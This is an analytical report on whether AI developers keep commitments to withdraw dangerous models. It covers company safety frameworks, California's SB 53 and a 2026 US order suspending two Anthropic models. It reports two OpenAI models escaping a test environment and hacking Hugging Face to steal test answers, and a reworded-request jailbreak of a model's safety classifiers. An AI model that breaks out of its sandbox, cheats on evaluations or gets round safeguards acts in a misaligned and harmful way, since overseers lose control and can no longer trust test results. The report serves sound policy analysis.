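In the earlier worked example, withdrawing a model would cost its developer $300 million, and keeping it would cost an expected $80 million. Suppose the developer had promised to withdraw the model if the chance of disaster reached 10%, and it now has. Breaking the promise would save $220 million, so a company that cares only about profit will break it unless doing so would cost more than that. If the company thinks it has an even chance of escaping punishment, the penalty has to exceed $440 million.

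If a $220 million penalty were certain to be imposed, the company would withdraw the model once the chance of disaster reached 10%, rather than 37.5%. Withdrawal becomes worthwhile for everyone combined at just over 5%, and the penalty would have to be about $259 million to make the company withdraw at that point.

Instead of risking a fine, a developer could deposit money that it would forfeit if it broke its commitment, or sign a contract that lets others claim damages. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how people make promises and threats believable by giving up the freedom to go back on them, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. He counted being open to lawsuits as an advantage, because people are reluctant to rely on the word of someone they cannot sue. So far, developers have mostly risked damage to their reputations.

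A large penalty for breaking a promise achieves little if the company can cheaply rewrite the promise first. If breaking it would cost $250 million and rewriting it would cost $20 million in bad publicity, the company will rewrite it. Anyone who wants to rely on a framework therefore needs to know who can change it, as well as its current terms.

Developers also have honest reasons to change their frameworks, since they keep learning about the risks. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company revised a promise because it had learned something or because keeping the promise was about to cost it money. The timing of the change and whether it weakens the promise offer some evidence.

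### What the frameworks cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines two levels for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards. Both rules apply before customers have the model.

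The framework has some provisions for models already in service. OpenAI reassesses a released model if the company significantly changes the conditions of use, for instance by letting customers retrain the model. If OpenAI finds evidence that its safeguards are failing, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can also speed up the process in an emergency. But the framework specifies no finding that would oblige OpenAI to withdraw a model. In the same version, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards, although a drill is a good way to learn whether a company can withdraw a model quickly.

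The framework would not have helped with GPT-4o. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tracks only capabilities whose harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. A model that gradually deepens some users' delusions fits none of the framework's three categories. OpenAI handles effects on users' emotional well-being through other policies.

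Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Changes to the framework follow the same process, so the executive who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold can also approve a new definition of that threshold. An early critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the company had not said how sure it must be that its safeguards work, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

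The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers models in service more fully. It requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and to explain whether their benefits justify those risks. If Anthropic concluded that they did not, ignoring that conclusion would be embarrassing, but the policy does not require withdrawal. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an Anthropic employee, decide what to do about deployment.

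The other large developers' 2025 frameworks also deal mainly with development and release. In the table, "the company" means that no outside body has to agree.

| Document | What it covers | Who judges | Who can change the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | Development and release; reviews of safeguards after release | Chief executive or delegate; the board can reverse | The same people |
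| Anthropic (July 2026) | Training and release; regular risk reports on models in service | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Mainly release; updates to the safety case afterwards | Internal governance bodies | The company |
| Meta (2025) | Development and release | Senior managers | The company |
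| Microsoft (2025) | A pause in development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough | Executives or their delegates | The company |
| Amazon (2025) | Mainly release | The company | The company |
| xAI (2025) | Development and release; possible temporary shutdown of a running system | The company | The company |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Development, release and models in service | The developer, under the European Commission's supervision | No single company |

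Of the company frameworks, xAI's comes closest to promising withdrawal. It lists a temporary shutdown among the steps the company might take if leaving a system running would make a catastrophe materially more likely, but the word "might" leaves the choice with xAI. The company's slow response to sexualised images made with Grok does not show whether it would act in such a case, because that harm was far below the level the framework addresses.

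Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they find its risks unacceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have signed the chapter, and Meta refused. Each developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk in its own framework and makes the first judgement about whether a model meets them. A company that wants to keep a profitable model can therefore comply with the Code by finding the risk acceptable, unless the European Commission challenges it.

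### Promises that depend on competitors

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause has a sound basis, since criminals may simply switch to the other system. But it also requires OpenAI to make a difficult judgment about the rest of the market, and the company would profit from concluding that it could reduce its safeguards.

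Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to its whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, published in 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophes without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

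On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. The company now recommends strict precautions for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk. Outside these situations it would "strongly consider" pausing. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors' models pose anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of its directors, must both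 approve the risk report.

The argument about competitors is stronger for training than for withdrawal. A developer that stops training may lose its lead, and with it some influence over how others behave. Withdrawing a model that is helping someone make a weapon immediately stops the help from that model, and is pointless only if an equally useful model is available elsewhere. Anthropic could have given up its promise to pause unilaterally and still promised to withdraw a released model under stated conditions.

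The timing of the change also matters. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said that such assessments were more subjective than it would like. The old policy required extra precautions above that threshold, and at least some of these may have been about to take effect. This does not show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid them. When it announced the new version, it cited more than two years' experience of the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and it had published an extra risk report for Opus 4.6 even though it considered the threshold uncrossed. But even people who sincerely believed in a promise would start to see its disadvantages most clearly when they were about to have to keep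 it.

Anthropic has made many smaller changes and logs them publicly with its reasons. After completing one set of evaluations three days late in 2024, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter deadline encouraged haste. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. It has also strengthened some rules. In April 2026, for example, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

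The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments with the February rewrite. Their complaint is understandable if they had taken the promise to pause as permanent. But a company breaks a promise when it acts against the text in force, and Anthropic openly changed the text before acting under the new one. Regulators and customers lose the protection they had counted on whether a company revises its promise or breaks it, but they can read a revision and plan accordingly, whereas they may learn of a breach only after it has done harm.

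### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold in 2026

The first public dispute of 2026 over OpenAI's compliance with its framework came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had rated the model High for cyberattacks. The safeguards listed for that level include protections against a model that misbehaves while the company is using it on a large scale internally.

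OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. The framework's phrase about long-range autonomy appears in the column that describes the risk, not in the one that lists the required safeguards. A plain reading of the list therefore favours the Midas Project, but OpenAI could reasonably answer that a safeguard is unnecessary without the risk it addresses. The framework did not assign an outside body to decide between the two readings.

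A more serious dispute followed in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. One was unreleased, and the other was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quoted several people who thought the models had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether they had, but said it was conducting a review and would publish the findings.

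The wording again left room for disagreement. A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought that a plain reading covered the July attack, but conceded that the flaws the models had used might not be severe enough. A model can also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, but whether it does depends on how new the attacks must be and how well defended the targets must be.

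The episode also exposed a gap in the framework, because Sol was already in service. OpenAI had instructions to halt *development* of a Critical model, but none for a Critical model that customers were already using. It avoided the question by continuing to rate Sol as High. It later reported that, according to retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, it had a reasonable case for leaving Sol in service, though the evidence came from OpenAI itself.

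At the end of July OpenAI reorganised the staff who would have to make such judgements. The Financial Times reported that it had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread the work among existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted in an update that OpenAI denied disbanding the team. OpenAI said that research leaders for each type of risk reported to its head of safety. Neither side disputed that responsibility now lay with separate senior staff. This arrangement may bring the assessors closer to the engineers, but TNW pointed out that it also leaves less clarity about who has the standing to declare that a model has crossed a threshold.

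The threshold came up again within days for Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI said that the new precautions had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It also promised a broader version of the framework. Most of the existing document dated from 2023,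 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the bigger test was whether the next version would make the emergency measures permanent.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on 1 September, it confirmed that the model was Critical and said that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with strengthened protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

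In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. The company instead released its first Critical model while it was apparently still rewriting the framework. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes how the company uses sandboxes, monitoring and other safeguards from training through to public release.

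### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it had promised to halt development only until it had specified adequate safeguards. It specified stricter controls, stopped the work that did not meet them, and released Astra only after testing the protections. It also accepted costly delays in a competitive market. In OpenAI's tests, Sol, the model already in service, tried to break into forbidden targets in 56% of simulated cases when run without its usual safeguards. Astra never did, so by that measure OpenAI released a safer model.

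Critics can answer that "halt" ordinarily means stopping, and that OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. The 2025 framework did not define which safeguards would be sufficient for a Critical model. OpenAI wrote those requirements while waiting to go ahead, then judged that it had met them. The threshold also may not have caused the two-week pause, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face. A company with no framework might have paused after such an embarrassing incident.

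On the public evidence, OpenAI did not clearly break its promise about Critical models, but the promise was worded so loosely that it would have been hard to break. OpenAI more clearly fell short of its expectation of an updated framework, though an expectation is weaker than a promise. The framework probably did some good by giving employees and outsiders a word for the danger and an occasion to demand an explanation. It is harder to say whether it changed what OpenAI did.

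Delaying a release is easier than withdrawing a product. No customer had used Astra yet, so nobody had built software on it or grown attached to it, and OpenAI could expect to recover most of the delayed sales. A company that interprets its commitments flexibly before a release would be under more pressure to do so once the model was earning money.

### What California's law adds

Before 2026, US developers' safety frameworks were largely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each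 violation.

In the worked example, the company would withdraw its model once the chance of disaster reached 37.5%. A $1 million penalty would lower that threshold to about 37.4%. The state would have to prove more than 220 violations to reach the $220 million that would make the company keep its promise. A finding against the company could also cost it money beyond the fine, because private plaintiffs might use the finding as evidence in their lawsuits and large customers might leave. Executives would have to guess at these losses during an emergency.

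The law also lets developers revise their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. It could therefore weaken a promise to withdraw a model just before it had to keep that promise, without penalty, as long as the new framework still met the law's requirements. But the publication rule makes secret revisions harder and lets journalists and employees compare the new text with the old.

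Companies can also choose how much to put in the legally enforceable document. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets the California and EU requirements. The company said that its *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. Separate documents make administrative sense because the laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways. But some of the most demanding promises may therefore be in a document that the attorney general cannot enforce directly. Anyone relying on a promise to withdraw a model would need to know which document contains it.

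### Designing a better trigger

A developer that wants to bind itself needs to state the trigger for withdrawal precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether it has been met. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" systems and "hardened" targets without giving a number or test for either word. A better trigger would name the test, the score that would require withdrawal and the people who run the test. The developer would publish these details before release, which would also make the trigger harder to reinterpret later, when the company knows which reading would cost it less.

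The commitment must also take effect early enough to prevent the harm, and ignoring it must have consequences for the developer. One way to achieve this is to make withdrawal the default, so that executives have to justify keeping the model. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for its own research in August 2026. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages several teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

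A developer could write a similar rule for a model in service. For example, if outside testers found a reliable way to get dangerous biological advice from the model, the developer would have 72 hours to block the attack. If the developer failed, only approved customers could use the model until the testers could no longer repeat the attack. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after the safeguards collapsed, so a 72-hour limit would leave a wide margin for that danger, but it would be too slow for harms that unfold within hours.

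The main objection to fixed triggers is that they will sometimes force a developer to withdraw a model for no good reason. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. In 2024 it turned one of its thresholds, for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help, into a checkpoint that only prompted further study, because it had concluded that the capabilities it first had in mind did not require its stricter standard. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. If the old threshold had required a withdrawal, customers would have lost a model over a danger that Anthropic no longer considered serious enough to justify the stricter standard.

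A trigger can give many false alarms and still be worth having if the disaster it prevents is large enough. In the worked example, a disaster costs the company and everyone else $5.8 billion in total, and a withdrawal costs $300 million. Nineteen withdrawals would cost $5.7 billion, so the trigger would be worthwhile even if 18 of them were unnecessary, as long as the other one prevented the disaster. This calculation leaves out what users lose in each withdrawal, which could be a great deal for a hospital that depends on the model. Executives would also probably change the rule before there had been 18 false alarms.

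Developers can make false alarms less disruptive by starting with a partial restriction. OpenAI already accepts false alarms when each one does little harm. In *Path to Astra*, it warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no direct connection to cybersecurity. On the API, the monitor stops the task. Withdrawing a model from everyone is a much larger step, but a developer could approach it in stages, first blocking a function, then restricting access, and then fully suspending the model as the evidence grew stronger.

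A developer could also let a named executive override a trigger, provided the reasons are published within a day. That would prevent some absurd withdrawals, but it would also bring back some of the discretion the trigger was meant to remove, so who holds the override matters a great deal.

### A binding rule that acted too late

US banking law shows that a trigger can be precise, public and legally binding and still fail. In the 1980s, regulators let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, a rule that limits regulators' freedom to wait. It divides banks into categories by their capital, roughly the value that would be left if a bank paid all its debts, and requires tighter restrictions as capital falls. Once a bank's tangible equity, a strict measure of capital, falls to 2% of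 its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or document why another course would be better.

This trigger avoids most of the weaknesses in AI developers' frameworks because it is a numerical threshold set by law, which a bank cannot rewrite. But the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in its 2011 review *Bank Regulation* that the rule had not prevented widespread losses to the deposit insurance fund during the financial crisis. Failed banks that had gone through the process cost the fund about as much, relative to their assets, as failed banks that had not.

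The GAO explained that capital is a lagging indicator. A bank's reported capital drops only after the bank recognises losses on its loans, and other signs of trouble often appear well before that. Regulators could act on those earlier signs but did not do so consistently. The GAO recommended that they consider adding other triggers. Regulators told the GAO that the rule still helped by encouraging banks to raise capital and making closures more orderly.

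For AI models, lawsuits and confirmed injuries are also lagging indicators. The Raine family sued only after OpenAI had restored GPT-4o, so a trigger based on such a lawsuit would not have stopped the company from restoring it.

OpenAI could have chosen an earlier indicator by promising to retire any model that did much worse than its successor on a test like its October 2025 comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5 in sensitive conversations. But test scores are noisier evidence than a death or a court judgment, so a developer that acts on them will restrict some models that would have done little harm.

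## What happened when the US government ordered two models withdrawn?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that evening, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until 1 July. The government judged the models too risky to keep available and Anthropic disagreed, so the episode is poor evidence of whether Anthropic would withdraw a model that it considered dangerous.

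Much of the public account comes from unnamed people on one side or the other. Tech Policy Press warned early on that almost everything known about the order was secondhand and that many sources had a stake in how others understood it.

### How the concern reached the government

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 9 June. Both are versions of one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was for the public. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations, and that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead when they blocked something in a high-risk area such as biology or cybersecurity. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI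 Security Institute and private organisations had helped Anthropic attack these safeguards for thousands of hours, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given the government the release date several times and that officials did not object (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power, found a narrower bypass within two days. By rewording a request, they got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him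 to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He added that other companies' most advanced models worried him too. According to Axios, at least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

So the warning came from outside Anthropic, and it may have reached people with the power to act partly by luck. How much luck was involved depends on why Amazon was testing the model. Fortune (2026) reported that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it, which would make the discovery less accidental. Some officials were already worried. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

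### Did Anthropic refuse to withdraw the models?

A US official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5 before ordering it to do so. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or remove the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly", according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and cited a national security threat without giving details.

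These accounts disagree about how much warning and explanation Anthropic received, but in both, the company left the models running after officials asked it to remove them. The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 pm. Anthropic complied only after Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, warning that ignoring it could bring criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to resist. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was the company's best public model and only three days old, and that the company had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month. Anthropic also had a technical reason, since it had examined the bypass and thought it minor. Either protecting revenue or sincerely seeing no danger would have led a company to refuse.

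Even so, Anthropic could have paused Fable 5 for a weekend while both sides looked at the evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is true, Anthropic's refusal of a short suspension led to a much longer one. A developer that expects the government to step in has a financial reason to withdraw a model early, even if it doubts that the model is dangerous.

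### From a ban on foreigners to a worldwide shutdown

Commerce required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether abroad or inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, whose access the order had not restricted. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived. Access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft ended too, while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

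Anthropic carried out this withdrawal while publicly objecting to it, so its speed did not depend on the company's willingness. The withdrawal's main weakness was its lack of precision. A developer that knew who its users were could have applied the kind of user-based restriction that O'Brien and colleagues recommended in 2023, and kept serving the customers whom the order did not cover. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control such as the ban on foreign employees might also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

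### How dangerous was the bypass?

That night, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without any bypass. In fuller tests later, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one demonstration of an exploit.

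These were Anthropic's own tests, but outside experts supported its view. The company had asked Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and has advised the US government, to review Amazon's report. She concluded that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that the order took a useful tool away from defenders.

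Sacks answered that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. The government's worry was reasonable, because Fable 5 was fit for the public only if its safeguards held back the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic had called too dangerous for general release. If a partner could get past the safeguards within two days, an attacker might later get further. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with weaker models showed that this bypass had unlocked little, but it did not rule out a more serious one later.

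Anthropic replied to that worry that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, so a small breach would expose only harmless or borderline work. On the public evidence, Anthropic was right about the bypass that Amazon found. The broader danger is harder to judge because the government explained so little of its reasoning. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, criticised the lack of independent validation and of any public written record.

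Anthropic objected to the process as well as the conclusion. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence.

### Can using a model count as an export?

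Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The department regularly uses these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States because the "deemed exports" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country.

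Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep goods and technology away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

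Lawyers doubt that either one reaches this far. People who use a hosted model such as Fable 5 never receive its weights or code, and in 2009, 2011 and 2014 Commerce itself advised that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power. The regulation on military intelligence also covers only a defined set of countries, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, but Commerce applied it to nearly everyone who is not American.

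Rozenshtein considers the government's legal framework at least plausible on its face, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. Commerce could also argue that access to a model gives away part of the technology, since a competitor can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument unconvincing because the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from them.

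No court has settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. Commerce can therefore try to order a withdrawal again. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that companies now know about the "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process for new models, S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to.

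### Was the order political?

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as its reviewer had not helped, because the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". These details suggest that hostility played some part. But Sacks denied any link to earlier disputes, and Kessler told the committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risk, not on a phone call. By late June Anthropic was no longer the only company affected, because the government was also reviewing an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

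The public record does not establish why the government ordered the withdrawals, but the procedure is also a problem for anyone relying on withdrawal. One department acted by private letter, without publishing a test that the models had failed. It could use the same procedure to withdraw a safe model if the developer had angered the White House, or leave a dangerous model in use if the developer had not.

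### A fix, a negotiation or both?

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks had stalled by Tuesday, but the government let the models return in stages over the next two weeks.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
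| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations approved by the government |
| From 1 July | The public, with a new classifier | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose its users. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the list of users at any time. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

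Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Their finding helps to justify the restoration but makes the original order harder to defend, particularly as Kessler had pointed to CAISI when the committee asked who assesses such risks. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying would make the model worse for defenders. Her first prediction looks too pessimistic, but Anthropic concedes that the new classifier interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often.

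Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard. Most of these promises concern future models and do not address the bypass that Amazon found. Lutnick nevertheless mentioned Anthropic's commitment to work with the government when he let Mythos 5 return. On 30 June he referred to the risks "now presented" by the models, as if the risks had fallen, but it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

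The repair and the negotiation probably both mattered. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass. Many security experts think this is impossible for any current model, so the government evidently settled for less. Anthropic had repaired Amazon's bypass, so restoring the models was not a reversal on that point. If the government's real concern was that someone would find another way to reach Mythos's abilities, Anthropic had reduced that risk but not removed it.

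The models stayed off for 18 days even though their developer wanted them back and was losing sales. A voluntary withdrawal might have ended sooner under that pressure. Nobody outside the talks knew what would end the suspension. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the criteria and the name of whoever would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

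Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale could become the basis for a withdrawal trigger. So far, Anthropic has promised only to start "preliminary mitigations" immediately for the worst cases, not to withdraw the model.

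### What customers lost

Legion has given the most detailed public account of harm to a customer. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion told the court Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform" and that the loss was eroding its viability. A company suing for access has reason to stress its dependence, and Fable 5 had been available for little more than three days. Still, if the claim is even partly true, a business can come to depend on a new model almost immediately. Legion had little to gain from suing Anthropic, because Anthropic's standard terms allow it to stop a service that has become illegal.

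Other customers could use Opus 4.8 instead, which limited the damage. Subscribers lost most of Fable 5's introductory offer, though Anthropic included the model in their plans for another week in July, covering up to half of their weekly usage. Organisations that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access for at least two weeks, and Glasswing partners outside the approved group waited longer.

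Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that the government could take similar action again and that doing so could damage the company's reputation with customers whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

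## Would an independent authority decide more reliably?

An independent authority, one that can order a withdrawal without bearing its commercial cost, could in principle decide more reliably than a developer with revenue to protect. No body now overseeing AI developers has everything it would need to do this. The European Commission comes closest, but there is no public record of it ordering a withdrawal. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced a withdrawal that Anthropic had resisted, but it acted by private letter and published no evidence. The longer history of medicine regulators suggests that an outside authority can resist pressure to bring a product back, though it often acts late.

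### Five tests of independence

An authority first needs access to incident reports, test results and usage data without waiting for the company to volunteer them. Second, it needs people who can interpret this material, since the company's engineers will usually know the model best. Third, it needs the legal power to end access to a model already in service, which is different from the power to block a release. Fourth, its members should not lose money, jobs or funding when the company loses sales.

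The last test of independence is a fair process, with a published standard, written reasons, a chance for the company and its customers to reply, and a route of appeal. If an authority never explains its decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether it acted on evidence or gave in to somebody powerful.

The table applies these tests to five bodies, using the public record up to early December 2026.

| Body | Access to evidence | Technical competence | Power to order a withdrawal | Protection from commercial cost | Fair process |
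|---|---|---|---|---|---|
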